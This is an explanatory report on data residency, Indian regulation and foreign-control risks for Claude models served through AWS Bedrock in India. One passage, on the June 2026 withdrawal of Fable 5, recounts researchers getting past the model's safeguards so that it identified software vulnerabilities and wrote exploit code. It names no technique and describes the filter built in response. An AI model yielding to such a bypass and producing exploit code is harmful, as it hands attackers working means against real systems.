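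This matters to Indian institutions that want Anthropic's most capable models, which AWS launched without an India profile. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 are unaffected.

### Where copies end up

AWS stores its abuse-detection records in the destination Region, which is Mumbai or Hyderabad with an India profile but could be any Region on the model's list with the global profile. If an Indian insurer mistakenly sends a claim file to Fable 5.1 through the global profile and Bedrock processes it in Tokyo, the record stays in Tokyo for up to 30 days. If the insurer made the same mistake with Opus 5, the file would still go abroad, but AWS wouldn't keep a copy there.

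Even with an India profile, data retention on Bedrock depends on the model. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks. These models include GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which have had India profiles since August. A bank that uses both Terra and Opus 5 may therefore have copies of some Terra prompts stored in Mumbai or Hyderabad, but no copies of its Opus 5 prompts. Eligible customers can ask AWS for zero data retention on the OpenAI models too.

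The retention modes govern what AWS keeps for its own purposes and don't affect the customer's own logs. A bank that chooses `none` but has turned on model invocation logging still stores its prompts, and anyone it gives access to can read them. With the global profile, one request from Mumbai to Fable 5.1 could leave a copy in Mumbai under the bank's control and another abroad under AWS's.

Prompt caching creates a shorter-lived copy. An application that sends the same long document with many questions can have Bedrock keep the repeated part for later requests. For Sonnet 5, AWS lets customers choose whether to keep it for five minutes or one hour. Caching is probably compatible with zero data retention, which AWS defines as writing nothing to durable storage, but a bank with a strict policy should ask AWS how it holds the cached text.

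Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception to the usual rules. Bedrock automatically checks images in prompts and outputs for such material and may block a request that contains it. AWS may then store the flagged material and have someone review it, solely to decide whether it shows abuse. AWS may also report the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, or another relevant authority. This also applies to customers with zero data retention.

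This will rarely matter for most banks, since loan files seldom contain pictures of children. But a health insurer might send Claude photographs of a child's injuries, and the automatic check could flag one by mistake. An AWS reviewer might then see a medical image that the insurer expected nobody outside the company to see. If AWS reported the case to the US organisation, information about it would leave India even though the model had run in Hyderabad.

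### What staff at AWS and Anthropic can see

Most requests to the three launch models should have no human reader outside the customer's organisation. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) calls this "zero operator data access" and says that neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic's can ever see customers' prompts and responses. The page on abuse detection applies the same principle to all of Bedrock, subject to the checks for abuse and for child abuse images. The claim that operators can never see this data is therefore too strong, even for Opus 5, because a reviewer may look at a flagged image.

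Anthropic lacks access because of how AWS installs the models. *Amazon Bedrock*, an answer on AWS's customer forum, quotes AWS's explanation. In each Region, the Bedrock team runs a separate account for each model maker. Anthropic delivers its model and the software that runs it, and AWS copies them into that account. Anthropic can't enter the account, so it can't see the prompts, the outputs or Bedrock's logs. On Claude Platform on AWS, by contrast, Anthropic handles any retained data, and customers have to request zero data retention.

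The claim about AWS's own staff is harder for customers to assess. AWS owns the machines that process the prompts, so the claim depends on how it has built and locked down the system, which customers can't inspect from their own accounts. A test with the `none` mode shows which rule Bedrock applied to a request, but not whether an engineer with special access could read the machine's memory. For assurance about that, a bank needs an independent audit of AWS's controls and a contract that holds AWS to its description. Neither would settle whether a foreign court could order AWS to hand over data.

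## Which Indian rules require data to stay in the country?

In August, Anthropic said its most promising public projects in India, with state governments, health programmes and similar bodies, involve personal data "that cannot leave the country", NDTV reported. Few Indian rules are that strict. The general law on personal data lets companies send it abroad. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks and payment companies, requires them to store some data in India but lets them process it elsewhere if they delete the foreign copy within a day. Rules that also require processing in India apply mainly to securities firms, telecoms operators and government work.

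### Storage, processing and transfer

An Indian data rule may govern where data is stored, where it is processed, or whether it may leave the country. The distinction matters for Claude because a model can process a document without anyone storing it.

Suppose the Pune bank sends a loan file to Opus 5 with the global profile, and Bedrock runs the request in Tokyo. AWS keeps no copy, so the file is only in India again once the summary comes back. The bank has complied with a storage rule, but it would have broken a processing rule or a ban on transfers. If the bank sends the same file to Fable 5.2 without zero data retention, AWS may keep a copy in Tokyo for up to 30 days, and the bank breaks the storage rule too.

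An institution under a storage rule therefore needs to know what data AWS stores at least as much as where the model runs. Only institutions whose rules cover processing or transfer need the India profile to comply.

### The personal data law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) covers digital data about any identifiable person, such as a borrower's income or a patient's phone number. The Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government explainer, describes a data fiduciary as the entity that decides why and how to process personal data, and a data processor as one that handles it on the fiduciary's behalf. For the loan file, the Pune bank is the fiduciary and AWS is its processor.

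India's data protection law permits transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. Rule 15 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) lets a fiduciary send personal data out of India, subject to any requirements the government sets about making it available to a foreign state or a body that state controls. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* gives the same reading of the rule. The Act also lets the government name countries to which data may not be sent, and it leaves stricter sector rules in place, so payment companies must still follow the Reserve Bank's rules.

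Sending data abroad doesn't take it outside the Act either. *A New Dawn*, a guide by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, explains that the Act covers foreign processing connected with offering goods or services to people in India, so the bank owes its borrower the same duties whether the model runs in Hyderabad or Tokyo.

The Rules contain one possible localisation duty. The government can designate an organisation as a significant data fiduciary, for instance because it handles a large volume of sensitive data. Under rule 13, such an organisation must keep in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's recommendation, along with "the traffic data pertaining to its flow". If the government specified loan records, a designated bank couldn't send them to Claude through the global profile, even for a few seconds. The traffic data requirement might also cover logs,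 so a bank that copied its CloudTrail entries to a security team in Singapore could break the rule even if the loan files never left India.

Neither rule is in force yet. The ministry issued the Rules in November 2025, but only the provisions that set up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect at once. The provisions on registering consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, took effect a year later. Everything else, including the rules on notices, security, retention and transfers, starts 18 months after publication. eWeek, citing the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the date as 13 May 2027. Until then, 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act govern how companies handle sensitive personal data. They too allow transfers abroad, if the recipient gives the data the same protection and the transfer is necessary for a contract or the person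 has agreed to it.

Some accounts of the October launch were therefore wrong about the law. Rediff linked the service to "local data processing norms" under the DPDP Act, which has no general norm of that kind. The Mahindra Group's Mohit Kapoor told Business Standard that the Act was making data sovereignty a business imperative. That is a defensible commercial judgement, since a large group might be designated later and wouldn't want to rebuild its systems in a hurry, but the Act doesn't currently require data sovereignty. Companies are nonetheless preparing for the Act. *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) described it as one of the toughest compliance tests the financial sector has faced.

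Under the Act, a fiduciary can be fined up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for failing to take reasonable security measures and up to ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach. The maximum fine is ₹150 crore for a significant data fiduciary that neglects its additional duties, such as those in rule 13, and ₹50 crore for breaking the general transfer rule. An ordinary bank with poor security therefore risks a fine five times the maximum for an unlawful transfer abroad, even if it stores its data in India.

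For now, there is nobody to impose any of these fines. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, pointed out in August that courts were already referring litigants to a board that existed only in law. The ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The same day, the government announced that companies could apply to register as consent managers, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), although the Rules require them to apply to the Board.

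### The Reserve Bank's rules

In April 2018, the Reserve Bank of India gave payment system providers six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. Scroll's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* reports that the bank wanted "unfettered access" for supervision. The order didn't mention processing abroad. The bank addressed this in 2019, a week after the commerce ministry said the bank would look into companies' concerns.

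The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* allows companies to process payments outside India, but they must then delete the data abroad and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever comes first. The rule covers the whole transaction record, including names, account details, passwords and timestamps. It applies to authorised payment companies and all banks operating in India. It also covers payment data held by their vendors, but the authorised company remains responsible for compliance.

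There are exceptions for international business. If a payment has a foreign leg, the company may also store a copy of the domestic part abroad. Foreign banks with earlier permission to store banking data abroad may continue to do so, except with domestic payment data. A company needs the Reserve Bank's approval to share payment data with an overseas regulator.

In May 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued similar directions on digital lending, in which a lender uses largely automated, remote processes to find, assess and pay borrowers. According to *Digital Lending Directions 2025* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, the previous guidelines required lenders to store data only in India, while the new ones expressly allow processing abroad if the lender returns the data and deletes it from foreign servers within 24 hours. Lenders must also certify that their lending apps comply,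 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reserve Bank of India Digital Lending Directions 2025*.

In November 2025 the Reserve Bank of India reorganised many of its rules into separate sets for each type of lender. The set for non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), as updated in April 2026, has a chapter on digital lending that includes a part on technology and data. A compliance officer should cite the set that applies to their institution, because the May 2025 document may no longer be in force.

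Banks that use Claude through AWS also have to follow rules on outsourcing. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) directions for commercial banks cover cloud computing whenever a failure could seriously disrupt the bank or a leak could seriously harm its customers. These directions don't apply to small finance banks, payments banks or regional rural banks, and foreign banks may depart from the technology provisions if the Reserve Bank accepts their explanation.

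These directions don't require cloud processing in India. A technology contract must provide for "storage of data only in India (as applicable)" under existing rules. "As applicable" refers to the payment and lending rules, so the clause adds no separate localisation duty. A bank that hires a provider abroad must monitor political and legal conditions there, specify which law governs the contract and secure the Reserve Bank's right to inspect the provider. A cloud policy must also cover data sovereignty and the risks of processing data in several places.

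A stricter chapter applies when a bank outsources a financial service, such as document processing, rather than only technology. Under this chapter, original records must remain in India. The bank must also ensure that foreign regulators and courts gain no authority over its Indian data or operations merely because the processing happens on their territory. The chapter could apply if the Pune bank hired a contractor to handle its loan documents and the contractor used Claude.

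None of these rules was written specifically for AI. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank proposed a framework for AI in finance that includes board-approved AI policies and human oversight. Its proposals bind a bank only where the Reserve Bank has turned them into directions.

### Securities, insurance, telecoms and government

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates exchanges, brokers and funds, has one of the clearest rules on processing. Its March 2023 cloud framework requires the firms it regulates to store and process their cloud data, including logs, within India. They must use data centres of providers that the electronics ministry has approved and that have a valid government audit. For investors incorporated abroad, firms must keep the original data easily accessible in India. A broker that sent client records to Claude through the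 global profile would break the processing rule even if AWS stored nothing.

SEBI included a further localisation requirement in its broader cybersecurity framework of August 2024, but suspended the requirement that December. A securities firm should check the current status of both texts before designing a system around either.

The insurance regulator's 2015 regulations required insurers to hold records of policies issued and claims made in India in data centres there, and the 2025 regulations that replaced them kept this duty. The duty covers records, and a claim file that stays in a foreign log for 30 days is much easier to describe as a record held abroad than a prompt that a foreign server reads and discards.

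The unified licence for telecoms operators forbids them to transfer subscribers' accounting information or user information to any person or place outside India, with exceptions for international roaming and billing, among others. A telecoms company that wants Claude to answer billing complaints therefore needs those requests processed in India if the prompts identify subscribers. India is moving operators from licences to authorisations under the Telecommunications Act 2023, so each operator has to check its own terms.

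For government work, the requirement usually comes through procurement. The electronics ministry approves cloud services for public bodies, and requires data centres in India and a government audit. Approval covers particular services and facilities, and the India profile can send a request to either Mumbai or Hyderabad, so a department needs to confirm that the approval covers Bedrock in both.

Since 2022, the national cybersecurity agency CERT-In has required companies and government bodies in almost every sector to keep 180 days of system logs within Indian jurisdiction. They may also keep copies abroad if they can produce the logs when asked. If a developer calls Claude in Virginia, the log entry would be stored outside India.

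The table sets out the position in December 2026. A crore is ten million.

| Rule | Who is bound | Data | What must happen in India | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPDP Act, general transfers (from May 2027) | Organisations handling personal data | Digital personal data | Nothing, unless the government restricts a transfer | Stricter sector rules still apply | Up to ₹50 crore |
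| DPDP Rules, rule 13 (from May 2027) | Significant data fiduciaries | Types the government specifies, with traffic data | Storage and processing; no transfer abroad | Data not specified | Up to ₹150 crore |
| Payment data direction, 2018 | Payment companies and banks | Full transaction records | Storage | Processing abroad with deletion within a day; foreign leg of a payment | Fines; limits on business |
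| Digital lending rules, 2025 | Banks and other regulated lenders | Borrowers' data in digital lending | Storage | Processing abroad with deletion within 24 hours | Fines; limits on business |
| Bank outsourcing directions, 2025 | Most commercial banks | Data given to outside providers | Storage where another rule requires it; original records when financial services go abroad | Some off-the-shelf software; explained departures by foreign banks | Fines; limits on business |
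| SEBI cloud framework, 2023 | Securities firms | Cloud data and logs | Storage and processing | Foreign investors' data, if the original stays in India | Fines; suspension of registration |
| Insurance record regulations | Insurers | Policy and claim records | Storage | Records outside the regulations | Fines |
| Telecoms licence | Operators | Subscriber accounts and user information | Storage and processing; no transfer abroad | Roaming and international billing | Fines; loss of licence |
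| Government cloud approval | Cloud providers, through public contracts | Data in the contracted service | Storage and processing | Terms of the contract | Loss of approval or contract |
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | Companies and public bodies | System logs for 180 days | Storage | Extra copies abroad | Fine or up to a year in prison |

### Three cases

The rules for the Pune bank's loan summaries depend largely on details unrelated to AI, such as how the borrower applied. If the borrower used a lending app, the bank must store the data in India but may process it abroad, provided it erases the copy there within 24 hours. If the borrower applied on paper at a branch, the digital lending rule probably doesn't apply. The 2018 direction covers any payment records in the file and also permits processing abroad.

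Indian processing therefore helps the bank, though no rule clearly requires it. Opus 5 under the global profile could meet the 24-hour limit because AWS stores nothing, but the bank would be relying on AWS's description of its own system to prove the erasure. It would also have to explain to its auditors a list of possible destinations that grows as AWS adds Regions. The India profile would avoid most of that work. If the bank used Fable 5.2 through the global profile and wasn't eligible for zero data retention, a 30-day record abroad would break the lending rule.

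The payment company's case is less settled. A customer says she never made a ₹40,000 card payment, and the company wants Claude to compare the transaction record with her earlier purchases. Under the Reserve Bank's guidance on disputes, a company may not keep payment data abroad for the whole period in which a charge can be disputed, and should fetch the data from storage in India when needed.

The 24-hour allowance for foreign systems starts when the payment is processed, so it has long expired by the time the customer complains, perhaps three weeks later. The company could argue that a model with zero data retention only reads the record, which remains stored solely in India. A cautious auditor could answer that the guidance permits foreign processing of payments but doesn't cover sending old records out again for an investigation. Both readings are plausible. Processing in India isn't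 expressly required here, but it is very helpful because the company doesn't have to win that argument. The company should still leave the customer's PIN and passwords out of the prompt, wherever the model runs.

Suppose a state health agency, the kind of customer Anthropic had in mind, builds an assistant that tells citizens whether they qualify for a hospital subsidy and tracks their claims. From May 2027, the DPDP Rules' standards for such services will require the agency to limit the data to what it needs, keep it accurate and secure, and give people a contact who can answer questions about its use. These standards don't mention where the processing takes place.

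The agency will still need Indian processing if its contract adopts the central government's cloud conditions. In that case, Anthropic's phrase is right about what this customer can buy, but not about the personal data law. A state may also add its own terms. Under the DPDP Act, location doesn't matter for an assistant that only gives out clinic opening hours and receives no personal data. But people type their symptoms and phone numbers into such assistants even when nobody asks, so the agency would be unwise to design the system as if they won't.

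### What local processing leaves undone

Running Claude in Hyderabad doesn't give the bank permission to use a borrower's data. Where the bank relies on consent, the DPDP Rules will require a notice in plain language that itemises the data and states the specific purpose. Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. If the bank collected salary slips to assess one loan and later uses Claude to search them for people who might buy insurance, it still lacks consent for that search, even if it uses the India profile. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that the government has since clarified the consent rules for children and people with disabilities, as well as the audit duties.

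Zero data retention helps with storage rules but may make it harder to comply with the DPDP Rules. Rule 8 will require a fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, even when a processor does the work. In the ministry's example, a company that hosts customer records with a cloud provider must make sure the provider keeps the data and logs for that year. The example concerns hosting, and it is unclear how far the rule applies to a prompt that AWS discards in seconds.

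The bank's safest assumption is that someone must keep the record and that AWS won't do it. Bedrock's default logs don't meet that need, so even a bank that has promoted its system as storing nothing might have to build a one-year archive in Mumbai before May and then protect it.

Security duties apply wherever the data is. The DPDP Rules list encryption, access controls, monitoring and backups among the minimum measures. After a breach, the bank must inform the people affected and the Board without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. The first report must include the location of the breach, which is one practical reason to know where each request ran.

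The Reserve Bank sets a shorter deadline: a bank must report a cyber incident within six hours of its provider detecting it. DSCI (2026), an industry body for data security, found the same limit in the cybersecurity directions that the Reserve Bank issued on 31 July with immediate effect. AWS may therefore have to notify the bank at night, whether the machines are in Hyderabad or Ohio.

Local processing helps more with inspection. The outsourcing directions require a bank to give its auditors and the Reserve Bank effective access to the provider's relevant data and premises, and to secure a right to inspect subcontractors. An inspector from Mumbai can visit a data centre in Hyderabad without a foreign government's permission. But the contract has to include the right to inspect, and a visit would reveal little about how Bedrock handles a prompt. The directions let banks pool their audits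 of a common provider or, depending on the risk, rely on recognised certificates, but the banks remain responsible for the result.

Anthropic's status is less clear. The directions define a subcontractor as a company that supplies material technology services to the provider. Anthropic supplies the model but, according to AWS, can't enter the account where the model runs. A bank's lawyers could reasonably argue either way on whether the Reserve Bank's inspection rights must extend to Anthropic. They should settle this in the contract before an inspector raises it.

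The directions also require the bank to have an exit strategy, with another provider or the bank itself ready to take over the service, and to assess the risk of depending on one supplier. When AWS withdrew Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June, customers had to use something else. An India profile pools two Regions, which helps if one data centre fails but not if the model becomes unavailable in both.

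The bank also remains responsible for decisions. The Reserve Bank forbids banks to outsource decisions to approve loans, including retail loans, or to accept that a customer has met identity checks. Claude may summarise the file, but if a loan officer approves whatever the summary recommends, 200 times a day and without opening the documents, the bank has come close to outsourcing the decision, even though a person signs it. The Reserve Bank's directions don't specify how closely the officer must review the file. The DPDP Rules will also require significant data fiduciaries to check that their software, including algorithms, is unlikely to endanger people's rights.

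### The argument over localisation

The best argument for keeping data in the country is that it helps regulators supervise companies. If a payment company fails or refuses to cooperate, the Reserve Bank can get access to a server in Mumbai under Indian law, but it may need help from the company or a foreign court to obtain records from Virginia. The company can promise access by contract, but that promise is least reliable when the company is insolvent or in dispute with the Reserve Bank, which is when the Reserve Bank most needs the records.

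The Reserve Bank has enforced its storage rule. In 2021 it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new domestic card customers because they had not complied. Mastercard's ban lasted about 11 months, and American Express's nearly 16. For a card network, losing new customers in a market of that size is far worse than a fine. But opponents of the rule can also cite this episode. They can argue that the Reserve Bank was able to put heavy pressure on foreign companies through their access to the Indian market even while their data was abroad, so it may not need the servers to be in India too.

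Opponents object mainly to the cost. Companies must duplicate systems they already have elsewhere and can no longer use spare capacity in other countries. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours open trade, estimated in 2014 that a localisation rule across the whole economy would cut India's output by 0.8 per cent. That figure is weak evidence of what today's sector rules cost, because it comes from an economic model of a much broader rule than India adopted, and data centres have changed a great deal since. AWS's prices are a narrower but more current measure. An Indian bank that chooses local processing gives up the global profile's discount of about 10 per cent.

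Localisation may also attract investment. eWeek reported that Amazon plans to spend more than $21 billion on cloud infrastructure in India between 2026 and 2030. India's data rules may be one reason, but a country with so many internet users would need more data centres anyway, so the total doesn't show how much of the spending is due to the rules.

The case for requiring inference to happen in India is weaker than the case for requiring storage there. A supervisor investigating a bad loan wants the file, the prompt, the output and the name of the officer who approved the loan. The bank can keep all of these in Mumbai even if the model ran in Tokyo, and after a request with zero data retention, nothing remains in Tokyo to inspect. The Reserve Bank seems to have reasoned similarly when it allowed foreign processing of payments in 2019 and of digital loans in 2025 but required the data to be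 stored in India. A rule that also requires processing in India needs a different justification, such as the risk that a foreign government could obtain the data while it is being processed abroad.

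## Does processing in India protect data from foreign control?

Processing in India only partly protects data from foreign control. If the Pune bank uses the India profile, its loan files no longer pass through Tokyo or São Paulo, where local governments might have some authority over the machines. But AWS and Anthropic are American companies, and US law can require a company to hand over data it controls anywhere in the world. A foreign supplier can also stop serving Indian customers, even if its servers are in India.

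Indian critics of foreign cloud companies often raise both problems together. Outlook Business' *India's Reliance on US Software, Cloud Services, Social Media Platforms* reports that the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, warned that Washington could disrupt banking, governance and defence by cutting off services or access to data. A S Rajgopal, who runs the Indian cloud company NxtGen, said in MIT SMR India's *India’s Digital Future Hinges on Getting the Cloud Strategy Right* that the global providers hold over 85 per cent of the Indian market.

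Disclosure and dependence need different remedies, though. If AWS deletes a prompt, a foreign court can't obtain it later, but deletion doesn't help a bank if the model it uses is withdrawn.

### How a US warrant could reach Mumbai

The main US law on disclosure is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which Congress passed in March 2018. It settled a dispute over the Stored Communications Act, an older law that US investigators use to obtain customers' data from technology companies. Microsoft had refused to hand over data stored in Ireland for a drugs investigation, and in July 2016 an appeals court agreed that the older law didn't cover it. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in April 2018 that the change had made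 the case moot.

Under the amended law, a provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. This duty therefore applies to a file that AWS stores in Hyderabad much as it does to one stored in Virginia.

Suppose US prosecutors believe that one of the Pune bank's borrowers defrauded an American company, and they want his loan file. Under US Department of Justice guidance, they should ask the bank first, if that is practical and won't compromise the investigation. *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the department's white paper defending the Act, quotes this guidance. The prosecutors could also send the Indian government a mutual legal assistance request, which can take many months.

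If they go to AWS instead, they need a US court with jurisdiction over a company that controls the file. Amazon has its headquarters in the United States, so jurisdiction over the parent company is easy to establish. Control may be harder to show if the bank's contract is with an Indian subsidiary. The Justice Department calls this a fact-dependent question, and *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act never defines that phrase. AWS must also be a provider the law covers. These include companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network, as AWS seems to do with Bedrock.

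A judge must then find probable cause to believe a crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant has to describe the data sought, so prosecutors couldn't demand all the bank's loan files just to search them for evidence. AWS may tell the bank about the warrant unless a judge forbids it. Under department policy, such a ban should generally last no more than a year, but AWS would have handed over the file well before it ended.

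AWS could object that disclosure would break Indian law. The Act lets the United States sign agreements with other governments to remove such conflicts. Without one, prosecutors might narrow their demand or request the data through a treaty instead. If they insisted, the court would weigh both countries' interests and could still order AWS to comply.

The Justice Department argues that the Act created no new power and that many other countries, including France, Brazil and Australia, claim similar authority over data held abroad. This is a fair answer to the charge that the United States is unusual, but the bank still faces the risk that a US court could obtain the file.

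The white paper also covers only criminal investigations. US intelligence agencies work under other laws, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't require probable cause that a foreign target has committed a crime. Orders under the act are normally secret, so an Indian customer would probably not learn of one.

### What AWS would have to hand over

AWS normally stores nothing from an Opus 5 request. If a warrant for stored data arrived after the request was finished, there would be no copy of the exchange in Bedrock, and Anthropic would have nothing to disclose either. With Fable 5.2, the warrant could cover any record kept for 30 days.

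Zero data retention also makes it harder for investigators to arrange data collection in advance. The Stored Communications Act lets them require a provider to preserve existing records, but not future ones. To capture the bank's future prompts, they would need a different order, such as a wiretap order, and AWS would have to be able to carry it out on a system that AWS says its own operators can't see into.

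Data stored outside the model is more exposed. The loan file the bank sent to Claude probably came from a database or document store, and if AWS hosts that store in Mumbai, prosecutors can demand the original. They can also demand the bank's invocation logs, if it has switched them on, and the one-year archive it may need to build for the DPDP Rules. The law covers records about a customer as well as content, so prosecutors could also demand CloudTrail entries, which show when the bank called Claude and with which role.

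Encryption can protect much of this stored material. If the bank encrypts its files with keys it keeps outside AWS, AWS can hand over only scrambled text. The CLOUD Act creates no power to make providers decrypt data, though it doesn't stop them from helping. Keys that AWS manages for the bank offer weaker protection because their security also depends on AWS's controls. No key arrangement protects the prompt during the seconds when the model processes it.

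The India profile makes little difference to US access. If the bank used the global profile and Bedrock ran the request in Tokyo, a US court would have the same authority over AWS, and AWS would still have no stored text to hand over. The India profile does reduce exposure to orders from third countries, such as a Japanese order addressed to AWS's operation in Tokyo, but this benefit is small for a prompt that AWS discards in seconds.

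Processing in Hyderabad also satisfies the Reserve Bank's rule that outsourcing abroad must not give foreign courts authority over a bank's Indian data. But that rule covers only authority based on where the data is processed, and US authority under the CLOUD Act comes from control over the company.

### Nayara Energy loses its email

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Tech Policy Press' *India's search for digital sovereignty* dates the suspension to 22 July. On 28 July, Nayara announced that it was suing Microsoft. The company said in a statement, carried in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), that Microsoft was restricting access to "its own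 data, proprietary tools, and products" even though the licences were fully paid.

Nayara lost its Microsoft service and, for a time, access to its records. It set up replacement email with the Indian company Rediff. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*, this let staff write to each other but couldn't recover the messages and files that Microsoft held.

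The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later, Microsoft said it had restored the service and was talking to the European Union about keeping it running, as Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reported. Nayara then dropped the case, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service.

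The sanctions in this case were European, though people often cite it as an example of American power. *The cloud is the new frontier of digital sovereignty*, from the Indian policy institute ICRIER, is wrong to attribute the episode to US sanctions and to say that Microsoft never carried out its threat. *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports Nayara's argument that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. The case is more worrying for an Indian customer than if the sanctions had been American, because it means that a supplier may follow the rules of any large market where it does business, and AWS and Anthropic both sell in Europe.

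The damage was limited, however, and the loss of email didn't stop Nayara's refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Nayara had cut output at the 400,000-barrel-a-day plant because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. A bank that had built its loan approvals around one supplier's software might fare worse if it lost access.

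### The order that withdrew Fable 5

The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 is closer to the Claude case because a US government order did remove an Anthropic model from Indian customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the 12 June directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

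The order depended on who was using the model, not where it ran, so an India profile wouldn't have helped. Having software send the requests wouldn't have helped either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies may have to control calls from internal tools and automated agents, as well as use by foreign staff.

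According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was issued because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to powerful new models and more information about misuse.

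The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and the three that India got in October are all from lines below Fable. That suggests the risk is greatest for models that Indian customers can't yet run in India. But Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of those three. If the government had applied its reasoning consistently, it could have withdrawn Haiku as well.

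Washington kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 for India after it released Fable 5, according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). S Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry, said the government had developed a way to test critical software using other AI models that were about 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. He gave no basis for that figure in the article, so his statement is better evidence of the government's plans than of the models' quality.

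Suppliers also withdraw models and change terms without government involvement, as with the closure of Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai and the data-sharing condition for Fable 5. Banks can usually plan for such changes because suppliers tend to give notice, but Anthropic's customers got no notice on 12 June.

### India's policy response

The Indian government said little about Nayara at first. Open Magazine's *Who Holds the Kill Switch?* complained that it had made no major public statement. In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that Indians were working on the world's platforms and urged young people to build India's own.

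Microsoft acted before the government did. In October 2025 it promised Indian public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure that it would tell them of any foreign government order to suspend service and seek legal remedies to keep the service running. Rediff's *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco* also lists new internal checks and a customer council. These promises are useful, but the one about orders might not have covered Nayara. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on its own "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions. Microsoft later blamed an automated "legacy" compliance system and said senior leaders now review decisions to suspend service.

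By April 2026, the Indian government was considering whether to require energy, telecoms and banking companies to use Indian cloud systems, according to Vision IAS's *Centre keen firms in critical sectors use ‘Made in India’ cloud systems* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express report from that month. If the government adopted such a rule and defined "Indian" by ownership, AWS's Mumbai and Hyderabad Regions might not qualify. In that case, a bank that had moved its work to the India profile would have to move it again.

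Policy has gone further for the government's own data. *Desi data to get top secret & A-B sovereign cover* (2026), Vision IAS's summary of a March Economic Times report, describes guidelines meant to keep sensitive government information off commercial public clouds. A state health agency that wants to use Claude would therefore have to check how the government classifies its data as well as where AWS processes it.

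After the June order, the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to make the country more self-reliant, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. Cobrapost's *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026) reported that in September officials were working on a "sovereign cloud" and consulting Amazon, Google and Apple about it. The sovereign cloud is meant to reduce India's dependence on these American companies, which already run much of what it would have to replace.

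Bharti Airtel, a telecoms company that itself sells cloud services, criticised India's rules on overseas processing as fragmented and asked for control of Indian data through a sovereign cloud, according to Business Standard's *Airtel seeks sovereign stack to control Indians' data processed overseas* (2026). Under a proposal from November, the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced systems, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether banks or insurers would count as critical sectors.

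### Why residency may be enough

Many Indian businesses regard a foreign model on Indian servers as a reasonable compromise. A day after the October launch, Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) described in-country inference as an emerging layer of AI sovereignty. Ahluwalia (2026), in *Why India’s Sovereign AI Requires Global Collaborations*, argued more broadly that India needs foreign partners to build sovereign AI.

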